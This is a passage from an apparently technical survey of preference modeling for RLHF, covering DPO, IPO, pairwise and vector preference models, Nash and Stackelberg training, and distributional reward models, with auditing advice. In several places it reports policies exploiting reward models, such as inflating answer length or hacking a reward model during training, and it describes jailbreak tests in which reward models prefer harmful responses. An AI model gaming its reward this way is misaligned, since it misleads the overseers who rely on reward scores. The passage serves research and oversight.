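The auditor also loses some checks. In ordinary RLHF, a team can test and repair the reward model before training a policy on it, but an implicit reward doesn't exist until the policy does. It also can't serve as an independent check on the policy, because it changes whenever the policy changes. Outsiders often can't compute the implicit reward because they don't have access to the reference model.

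The confidence implied by DPO's implicit reward can also be misleading. If every vote on a pair favors the same response, as is always the case with a single vote, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the concern that removing the learned reward model removes an important source of regularization, so DPO may end up always giving the same answer. An implicit reward gap that corresponds to a 99.9% preference might therefore reflect only long training.

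### Optimizing win rates with IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and works with preference probabilities directly. It maximizes the chance that the policy's response beats one written by a fixed opponent μ, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model:

P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(P(y ≻ μ)/τ), where τ has the same role as β and the win rate P(y ≻ μ) replaces the reward. This win rate is the average chance that y beats the opponent's responses.

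A win rate can't exceed 1, while a Bradley-Terry reward gap has no limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the reason IPO is less prone to over-optimization than DPO. Suppose again that 80% of annotators prefer y, and that the opponent writes y and y′ equally often. If a response matched against itself counts as half a win, y wins 65% of the time and y′ wins 35%. With τ = 0.1, the trained policy favors y by e³, or about 20 to 1, instead of a million to one. If every annotator preferred y, the odds would be e⁵, or about 148 to 1, whereas an exact Bradley-Terry fit would need an infinite reward gap.

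The same paper says that IPO allows for non-transitive preferences, and its objective does still make sense when preferences form a cycle. But *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the win rate as an ordinary reward function, with one number per response. This reward is a Borda count that weights each alternative by how often the opponent writes it. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities among the three explanations of opportunity cost, each explanation wins half its comparisons against an even mixture of all three. IPO would therefore leave the policy where it started, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, so an auditor couldn't find the cycle in the trained policy.

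Strength of preference is also hard to recover from an IPO policy. In practice, IPO minimizes the squared difference between 1/(2τ) and the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this sets the same target for every pair. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If 80 of 100 votes on a pair favor one response, the other 20 set a target of −5 for that response, and the average squared error is smallest when its log-odds rise by 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20. If the pair has only one vote, the target is 5 whether the preference was slight or overwhelming.

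An auditor also shouldn't read preferences directly from the policy's response probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, raising the odds of the chosen response by a factor of 148 still leaves the rejected one almost 7 times as likely. Dividing the policy's probabilities by the reference model's corrects for this.

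Even then, the difference between two implicit rewards doesn't show whether the policy has stayed close to the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Both probabilities could fall to a hundredth of their original level without changing the loss. The lost probability would go to other responses, which may never have appeared in the comparisons. An auditor should therefore look at each response's log ratio as well as the difference.

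### Models that read both responses

Direct preference estimation means learning P(y ≻ y′ | x) itself. The simplest method gives a language model the prompt and both responses, then trains it to predict which response the annotator chose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) does this by telling the model that it is an expert summary rater and asking it to answer 1 or 2. The probabilities don't have to come from scores, so the model can predict that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds.

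This freedom requires a lot of compute, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 passes through the model, while scoring them with a scalar reward model takes only 64.

The model also reads one response before the other, and the order can affect its prediction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, say that shuffling the order in the training data reduces this problem but leaves the predictions highly asymmetric. For example, a model might give A a 70% chance of beating B when A comes first, and B a 45% chance of beating A when B comes first, although the two figures should add up to 100%. An overseer can measure the discrepancy by running each pair in both orders, which takes twice the computation. The overseer should do this before drawing conclusions from any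 cycle, because order effects alone can produce one.

Pairwise probabilities, unlike scalar scores, don't depend on which other responses the annotators compared. Munos and colleagues see this as an advantage when developers collect data in rounds, because a team could add new comparisons to its existing pairwise model instead of training a new reward model each time the policy changes. But this argument assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a real pairwise model will be less accurate where it was trained on fewer comparisons.

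### Representing responses as directions

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the cost with their General Preference Model (GPM). It reads each response once, as a scalar reward model does, but produces a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into a preference probability. In the simplest version, each response gets two numbers, which define an arrow of length 1 from the center of a circle, and the formula is

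P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(λ · sin(θ′ − θ))

θ and θ′ are the directions of the arrows for y and y′, measured counterclockwise. The model computes λ from the prompt, and it sets how strong a preference can be. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the sine, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the order of presentation has no effect.

Placing the arrows for A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° reproduces the cycle. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so with λ = 0.80 the log-odds of A over B are 0.693, or ln 2, and A beats B two-thirds of the time. B beats C at the same rate because they are also 120° apart. Going from C to A means turning by −240°, which has the same sine as 120°, so C also beats A two-thirds of the time.

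Cycles are easy to spot in a two-number GPM. If all the arrows for a prompt fit within one half of the circle, the responses form a ranking, because each one beats every response further counterclockwise. A cycle requires arrows that surround the center. But rotating all the arrows for a prompt by the same angle leaves every probability unchanged, so a direction need not mean the same thing for two different prompts.

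Larger versions give each response several pairs of numbers. Each pair defines its own circle, and the model adds the log-odds from all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough circles, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise probabilities. They suggest that different circles might represent different qualities, such as helpfulness or style. An overseer would have to test this, because the model is trained only to predict preferences correctly and the circles have no labels.

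GPM's ability to learn cycles was tested on four datasets of cyclic preferences built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four. Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% correctly, and any ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. Because the test used new pairs from the dataset the models had trained on, the results show that GPM can represent cycles but are weaker evidence that it could predict them for unfamiliar prompts.

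The gains were smaller on RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons. GPM's best version raised the average score from 74.85% to 82.29% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.56% to 91.90% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains can't come from representing cycles, because RewardBench compares one better and one worse response per prompt, and two responses can't form a cycle. More likely, the vector model is easier to train or generalizes better for some other reason.

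Policies trained with GPM also wrote longer answers. Zhang and colleagues compared GPM with Bradley-Terry in 12 training settings, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12, but the lower win rate in 10 of them after the benchmark corrected for length. In one setting, the GPM policy's responses averaged 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 for Bradley-Terry. Using a model that can express more kinds of preference evidently doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a simple preference for longer answers.

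### Separating rankings from cycles

Suppose there is a fourth explanation, D, that nearly everyone prefers to A, B and C. A single circle cannot represent this preference because the arrows for A, B and C surround the center, so wherever D points, at least one of them will beat it. Adding circles helps in particular cases, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle for which they cannot represent a response that beats every member.

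Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) solves this by adding an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds of y over y′ = [r(y) − r(y′)] + [vᵀWv′]

The first bracket is the scalar part. The second is the cyclic part, in which v and v′ are the two responses' vectors and W applies the GPM formula. With λ = 0.80, the cyclic part can shift the log-odds by at most 0.80. If D has a score of 3 and the others have 0, D therefore beats each of them at least 90% of the time, while A, B and C can keep their two-thirds cycle.

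Huang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to about 75%, the level a model reaches if it gets all three comparisons with the dominant response right and guesses at random on the three within the cycle. Accuracy then rose towards 100%. HRC finished the first stage sooner than GPM, and the two-number version of GPM never learned the cycle.

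They also compared the models on RewardBench 2, where the task is usually to pick the best of four responses. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Numbers per response | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM | 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM | 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC | 2 + 1 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC | 4 + 1 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

On Llama, GPM was no better than Bradley-Terry, losing the advantage it had on the original RewardBench. HRC's best version led its closest rival by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. On Llama, it did better than Bradley-Terry on factual questions but worse on mathematics (60.11% against 64.48%). Small design choices affected scores by about as much as HRC's lead. Removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 lowered the 2 + 1 version's Llama score by 0.97 points and raised the 4 + 1 version's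 by 0.58.

HRC appeals to overseers mainly because it seems to separate the part of people's preferences that forms a ranking from the part that forms cycles. In theory, this reading is valid only if the vectors average to zero, meaning the cyclic part favors no response overall. Huang and colleagues checked the 2 + 1 version trained on Gemma and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some ordinary ranking.

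A little algebra shows how. Write each vector as v = m + u, where m is the average vector and u is the response's difference from it. The cyclic part then becomes

vᵀWv′ = [h(y) − h(y′)] + uᵀWu′, where h(y) = uᵀWm

The bracket is a difference between two scores, so the "cyclic" part contains a second scalar reward, h. Huang and colleagues found that the average vector is about 0.53 long. With λ = 1, h can range from −0.53 to 0.53, so the difference in h between two responses can be as large as the cyclic part's maximum. An overseer could put two responses in the wrong order by treating r as the complete ranking, or find cycles that don't exist by treating a large cyclic part as proof of a cycle.

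An overseer can avoid both mistakes by subtracting the average vector of the responses to each prompt, adding h to the scalar part, and treating only the remainder as cyclic. The average has to be taken separately for each prompt because it could be zero over the whole dataset but large for each prompt. A simpler check is to add up the log-odds around a loop of three responses, since all differences between scores cancel there, whichever part of the model they come from.

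Most reward datasets contain too few loops of comparisons to determine how much of a preference belongs in the scalar part and how much in the cyclic part, so the split depends on how the developers designed and trained the model. To make the cyclic part meaningful, they would need to collect all three comparisons for many sets of three responses.

### The Nash equilibrium

Without scores, there may be no best response for the policy to learn. In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always gave the concert example (A) would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always gave the single sentence (C). Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

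π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

This is a game in which each player picks a policy and wins when people prefer its response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. In the equal cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each explanation a third of the time. Any challenger then wins half its comparisons. For example, a policy that always gives A wins half the time against A, two-thirds of the time against B and one-third of the time against C.

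If the groups are unequal, the equilibrium can disagree with the scores. Suppose, as before, that 40% of annotators rank the explanations A, B, C; 35% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. Bradley-Terry gives B the highest score, but the Nash policy chooses A 50% of the time, C 30% and B only 20%. B gets its high score mostly by beating C. But 65% of annotators prefer A to B, so a good opponent could easily beat a policy that relied on B by choosing A, and would rarely choose C.

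The Nash policy is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. With no KL penalty, a policy that maximizes Bradley-Terry scores always gives A if the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators, and always gives B if they make up 33%, 34% and 33%. The Nash probabilities stay between 32% and 34% in both cases. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that the Nash policy better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

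An overseer might still object to a policy that answers the same question differently each time for no reason the user can see. Mixing also doesn't always give each group its favorite explanation. In the equal cycle, every user gets their favorite a third of the time and their least favorite a third of the time.

The Nash policy also misses some disagreements because it depends only on average win rates. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a response some people love and others hate can therefore look the same as one everyone finds acceptable. This happens in the earlier case, where half the population ranks the explanations A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly, so every policy is a Nash equilibrium, and nothing favors the compromise C. Horwitz and colleagues propose replacing the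 average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

Even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right, a policy can earn a higher average reward than another and still lose most comparisons with it. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 1, while another writes a response that scores 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy's average reward is higher, at 2.5, but people prefer the first policy's response about 55% of the time. Choosing between reward and win rate is therefore a decision about what to value, and an overseer should know which one the developer has chosen.

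In practice, developers add a KL penalty to the game, which guarantees a single equilibrium policy π*, proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). This is the IPO formula with π* as its own opponent. Each response therefore has a single number, its win rate against π*. An overseer can estimate this win rate by sampling, but it will change if the policy does.

The penalty also pulls the policy away from the equilibrium of the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures this distance with the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best challenger's win rate exceeds 50%. The gap is zero at the equilibrium. If a policy always answers A in the equal cycle, the best challenger is C, which wins 67% of the time, so the gap is a third. An overseer can't search every possible challenger but can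 look for responses that regularly beat the policy's own.

A policy trained only to beat its latest version could cycle, moving from A to C, then to B, and back to A. To avoid this, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, has the policy compete against a mixture of itself and the reference model, with the pairwise model's preference probability as the reward. They prove that an idealized version converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the policy against several opponents at once, including earlier versions of itself, to reduce cycling.

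Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD policy beat the RLHF policy in about 60% of comparisons. They warn that this doesn't show Nash methods are better, because the two policies learned from different preference models that might not have been equally good.

In the same experiment, a policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model, an objective similar to IPO's, beat that model 94% of the time but won only 15% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. Once a policy nearly always beats its opponent, it can't learn much more by training against that opponent. The team didn't tune each method separately, so better settings might have reduced the difference.

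### Letting one policy answer another

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, change the game so that the players move in turn. A policy called the Leader writes a response. A second policy, the Follower, reads it and tries to write one that people will prefer. The Leader learns to write responses that are hard to improve on. (The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.)

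This game has a solution without random mixing. In the population of 40%, 35% and 25%, the Follower can beat A with C 60% of the time, B with A 65% of the time, and C with B 75% of the time. The Leader therefore chooses A, whose worst loss is the smallest. With no KL penalty, the three approaches give different answers to the same prompt:

| What the developer optimizes | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | Always B |
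| Nash equilibrium | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | A, then C if the user asks for another |

All three policies come from the same votes, so an overseer can't evaluate a preference model without knowing what the developer does with its output.

The Follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask again. If the three groups are equal, a user has a 56% chance of seeing their favorite within two tries from the Nash policy and a 70% chance within three. If the Follower supplies every answer after the first, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because it moves around the cycle from A to C to B. With only three responses, a much simpler method that never repeats an answer would do equally well.

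In experiments with a small model, Pásztor and colleagues found that the Leader and a Nash policy performed about equally well, while the Follower's response beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time. The same preference model guided training and scored these comparisons, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its errors.

In a larger experiment on outside benchmarks, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On a test of whether responses obey explicit instructions, the Leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the Follower scored only 61.9%. The untrained model scored 59.9% when it had to revise an earlier answer, which suggests that the longer prompt, not the training, caused the Follower's low score. Either way, the Follower's responses, which the AI judge preferred, were less likely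 to do exactly what the user had asked.

### The cost of learning each pair separately

Unlike an unrestricted pairwise model, a scalar reward model can learn about A and B from comparisons that involve only one of them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), which is mainly about searching for errors in such models, calculates the pairwise model's resulting disadvantage in a simple example.

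In this example, one prompt has K responses, and n people vote on every pair. As the best case for the scalar estimate, we assume that true scores exist and that the chance of preferring one response to another is 50% plus the difference between their scores. This is simpler than Bradley-Terry, which uses a logistic curve. The pairwise estimate is the share of a pair's votes that each response receives. The scalar estimate scores each response using all K−1 of its comparisons, then subtracts one score from the other.

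Formenti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is no more than

- √(log(K(K−1)/δ) / 2n) for the pairwise estimate
- √(2(K−1) log(2K/δ) / nK²) for the scalar estimate

For 16 responses, 100 votes per pair and 95% confidence, these limits are about 21 and 9 percentage points. Their ratio grows roughly with the square root of K, the number of responses, so it doubles from about 2.4 with 16 responses to 4.8 with 64.

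Both figures are upper limits, so their ratio may not match the ratio of the actual errors, but a direct calculation for this example supports the conclusion. If all the pairs are close to even, the standard error on one pair is 5 percentage points for the pairwise estimate and 1.8 for the scalar estimate. The pairwise method would need eight times as many votes to match the scalar estimate.

The advantage disappears if true scores don't exist. In the two-thirds cycle, the scalar estimate for every pair tends towards 50%, and more votes won't correct this 17-point error. The pairwise estimate's standard error falls below 17 points once each pair has more than eight votes. But for a cycle of 51% majorities, the scalar estimate is wrong by only 1 point, and the pairwise method needs about 2,500 votes on each pair to do as well. Unless a developer has a very large labeling budget, it's better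 to ignore weak cycles than to try to learn them.

Practical pairwise models apply what they learn from one pair to others. A network that reads both responses does this through shared parameters, and GPM restricts the possible patterns further by representing each response with only a few numbers. These models should therefore need a number of labels between the two estimates, but the example doesn't show where in that range.

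Formenti and colleagues look at the largest error rather than the average because policy training favors responses that the preference model overrates, so a few large errors can do more damage than many small ones. A pairwise model fitted to too few votes could therefore be easier to exploit than a scalar reward model, even though it can represent preferences that the scalar model can't.

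## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model scores each response on its own, as a scalar reward model does, so it doesn't have to compare every pair. But it predicts a range of possible scores instead of one. If half of annotators love a joke and half hate it, a scalar model has to give it a score somewhere in the middle, while a distributional model can predict a wide range of scores, so an overseer can see that opinions differ.

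### How votes become distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 as a response to hidden context, and called it distributional preference learning. The simpler of their two versions gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve (a normal distribution) of scores. To predict a vote, the model in effect draws one score from each response's curve and picks the higher. The training loss for a comparison in which an annotator preferred a to b is

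loss = −log Φ((μa − μb)/√(σa² + σb²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt has a mean of 1 and a safe refusal has a mean of 0. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators prefer the harmful answer. If the harmful answer's standard deviation is 2, the prediction falls to 69%.

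The categorical version does without the bell curve. It takes ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and gives each response a probability for each score, so a divisive response can have one peak near 0 and another near 1. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the chance that a beats b:

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ|a) p(uⱼ|b) wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if score uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, 0 if it is lower, and ½ if they are equal.

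Both versions provide a summary of a whole dataset:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²])

Var(μ) measures how much the mean score varies from one response to another, and E[σ²] is the variance of each response's score distribution, averaged over responses. If these are 4 and 1, r² is 0.8, so the visible text accounts for 80% of the variation in scores and hidden context for the other 20%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The model correctly gave wide distributions only to the options above 0.8.

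### Using the spread against jailbreaks

They then trained both versions on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels and the mixture, without telling the models which instruction the annotators had followed. The resulting r² values were:

| Training labels | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

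The hidden instruction lowered r² in both versions. But r² was 0.53 once for a mixture and once for a single objective, so an overseer can't set a general threshold below which a dataset is suspect. To keep training stable, the team added a term to the categorical loss that rewards spread-out distributions, which is part of why the two versions aren't comparable. The team also relabeled half the comparisons, which probably made the drop larger than it would be in the original data.

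The jailbreak test used 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, along with its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Score used | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
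| Mean and variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1% quantile is the score that a response's distribution exceeds 99% of the time. In the earlier example, it is about −3.7 for the harmful answer with the wide distribution and −1.2 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher by this measure despite its lower mean.

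The safety gain came from using the spread of the predicted scores, not from predicting a distribution alone. When scored by their means, both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Switching from the mean to the low quantile cut the categorical model's mistakes from 60 to 25. This is a 2023 result from a small model, Llama 2 7B, and the team tested only the reward models, without training a policy on them.

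Scoring by a low quantile can also reject answers that most people prefer. Suppose 70% of people would rate a joke 5 and the rest would rate it 1, while everyone would rate a bland alternative 2. The joke's average is 3.8, but its 1% quantile is 1, so the bland answer wins. A small minority can therefore veto an answer. That is attractive when the minority is worried about weapons, but much less so when it dislikes a joke, so an overseer should know which quantile the developer chose and for which prompts.

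### Disagreement is different from lack of data

A wide distribution in this method is supposed to mean that people disagree or objectives conflict, not that the model has seen too little data. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the distributions needn't narrow even with unlimited data.

Suppose 1,000 people rate one response, half giving it 1 and half giving it 5. The standard deviation of the ratings is 2, but the average of 3 is accurate to within about 0.06. Two people rate another response, and both give it 3. Their ratings have no spread, but two ratings are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. More labels would help with the second response, but the first already has enough, and the developer has to decide whose preferences to serve.

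Ensembles and Bayesian models estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited data. An ensemble trains several reward models, or several small scoring layers on one language model, and measures the standard deviation of their scores. Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible values for the model's parameters and calculate how much the score varies across that range. Ideally, an ensemble's members would all score the first response close to 3, because each would have learned that average, but their scores for the second would differ.

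*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several such methods and found that the size and starting point of the underlying language model mattered most. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, and the paper suggests they would have gotten better results with models already tuned for reward modeling.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates disagreement from ignorance for AI judges. It treats disagreement as a property of the annotator pool that extra labels can't reduce, so a judge that correctly predicts an even split has made no error. It treats ignorance as a gap in what the developer knows about that pool.

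Developers often merge the two kinds of uncertainty again when they use them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the variance across an ensemble and the variance across human ratings to adjust how attractive an action looks. This method assumes that the reward can be badly wrong only where at least one of these variances is high. That assumption fails when everyone shares the same mistake. If all annotators favor longer answers, the ensemble will learn the same preference, and both variances will be low.

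### Why votes alone don't determine the spread

The mean-and-variance loss depends only on the ratio of the score gap to the combined spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number therefore leaves all predicted votes unchanged, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves.

Doubling every score doesn't change r². But scores are comparable only within a prompt, as with scalar rewards, so each prompt's scores can be stretched or shifted separately without changing the fit. That does change r², and it means a spread of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another may not reflect any difference in disagreement.

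The problem is worst where an overseer most needs to know the spread, as in populations (a) and (b) from earlier. People in (a) are indifferent among A, B and C, and people in (b) are firmly split, but in both populations every pair gets an even vote. A reward model that gives all three answers the same mean fits those votes perfectly, whatever spreads it predicts. Ratings would distinguish the two populations. If people in (b) gave 3 to their favorite, 2 to the middle option and 1 to the last, A and B would each get 3 from half the people and 1 from the other half, while C would get 2 from everyone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for this kind of absolute feedback because pairwise choices obscure differences between people, even when the developer releases every annotator's label.

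The anchor study's own remedy is to add two coarse labels to each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 3.9, because 40% of people put the response below the low bar and another 40% put it above the high one.

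Without anchors, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little to the score. Anchors weakened the correlation. In models trained on MultiPref, they also raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, compared with 71.7% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. During policy training, the policy soon began to hack the reward model without anchors, while training with the anchored versions stayed stable.

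These gains may have little to do with disagreement. The team created the anchor labels by applying two thresholds to scores from an existing reward model or from AI judges, rather than asking people whether responses met the thresholds. The anchored models therefore learned from stronger models that weren't used to train the baselines. Since each response had just one such score, the anchor labels contained no disagreement between people. An overseer would have to compare the resulting spreads with real divided votes before relying on them.

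### Detecting pairs that divide people

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for several kinds of reward model, using individual annotators' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested whether each model could identify the pairs on which annotators' preferences strongly diverged.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

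For scalar models, they used a small score gap as the sign that a pair divided annotators. For mean-and-variance models, they also used large standard deviations. They trained a third kind of model, a classifier, on HelpSteer2's ratings to predict what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. For this model, they measured divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, a product that is highest when half of annotators choose each extreme.

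| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B (scalar) | 0.400 | – |
| Skywork 27B (scalar) | 0.494 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Ratings classifier | – | 0.648 |

The new loss uses information that the 2023 loss ignores. A difference of less than 0.5 between the two drawn scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match its probability of each outcome to the share of annotators who chose it. The fixed cutoffs also give the scores a unit, which plain votes don't, because doubling every mean and spread would predict fewer ties. On MultiPref, the 2023 loss predicted which response people preferred with only 53.3% accuracy,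 compared with 66.4% for the new loss and 66.3% for Bradley-Terry.

Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 means that it tended to give divided pairs *larger* score gaps. Reversing the rule, so that large gaps signal division, would have raised the AUROC to 0.600, close to the best result on MultiPref. But nobody would have known to reverse it without the individual labels, and reversing it would have helped the other scalar models much less.

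If a reviewer has time to read 100 of 1,000 MultiPref pairs and picks them at random, about 11 will have significant preferences in both directions. Picking the 100 pairs that the best detector (AUROC 0.615) ranks as most likely to be divided would raise that to about 20, assuming the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided and other pairs. On HelpSteer2, where the best AUROC is 0.648, the number would rise from 15 to about 30 under the same assumption.

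That roughly doubles what the reviewer finds per hour, so the detector is worth using to decide where to buy extra labels. But the rest of the data isn't safe to ignore, because about 10% of the 900 MultiPref pairs that the detector didn't flag would still be divided, barely less than in the whole dataset.

Zhang and colleagues tried such a review on WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge grades answers to real users' requests. They ran the ratings classifier on five leading models' answers and read the 50 prompts it scored highest. Eight of these requests were ambiguous, and in another 21 cases some models had complied while others had refused. In all 21, the benchmark's judge preferred the answer that complied, a bias that the benchmark's average scores would have hidden. But the team didn't report reading a comparison set of unflagged prompts, so it is unclear how much the classifier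 helped. Choices between complying and refusing had accounted for only 4–5% of the disagreements in their earlier taxonomy, which suggests that the classifier is better at finding conspicuous disputes than typical ones.

### Quantile, diffusion and Bayesian models

Several models from 2026 avoid fixing the shape of the distribution in advance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict a set of quantiles. For the 90% quantile, a guess one point too low adds 0.9 to the training loss and a guess one point too high adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest at the score that 90% of ratings fall below. They then use ratings held back from training to set the width of an interval that should contain at least 90% of new ratings.

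The interval widths help identify predictions that are likely to be accurate. On the half of HelpSteer's test items with the narrowest intervals, the model's scores explained 54% of the variation in ratings. The best rival method explained 53% on the half with its most confident predictions, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on a random half.

Pan and colleagues, however, treat a wide interval as measurement noise, so an overseer shouldn't take it as a measure of disagreement. They reduce a response's influence on the policy as its noise increases. A response whose noise variance is four times the variance of the real differences in reward keeps only a fifth of its influence. This makes sense if the reward model is uncertain, but if people are divided, the policy learns least from the responses they disagree about. The proof that the intervals are reliable for individual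 responses, rather than only on average, also assumes that ratings have a single peak, which rules out a response that half of people love and half hate. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of full policy training to future work.

The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) can predict a distribution of any shape, with any number of peaks. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of scores. Wang, He and colleagues checked the results against repeated human annotations, and they found more peaks where people disagreed more.

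That result is encouraging, but the meaning of a peak depends on the training data. One version learned from ratings of up to 19 qualities. Another learned from 273,000 pairs without ratings, so the team invented target scores that placed the preferred response one point above the rejected one. Two peaks from this second version could simply mean that people had chosen some similar responses and rejected others.

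The Bayesian model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) has separate random variables for the two kinds of uncertainty. One set describes each response and is meant to capture ambiguity in people's preferences. The other contains weights shared by all responses and captures the model's uncertainty about what matters. The reward is the product of the two, and the model pushes most of the values towards zero. With 40,000 training comparisons, this method raised a small model's RewardBench score from 64.5% to 72.5% and cut the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.49 to 0.12 on a test designed to expose length bias. These are good reasons to use the model as a reward, but neither result shows that its estimate of ambiguity matches real disagreement.

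### Dice, cycles and who disagrees

A model that gives every response a normal distribution cannot predict a majority cycle. The chance that a beats b is above 50% only if a's mean is higher, so the predicted majorities always follow the order of the means.

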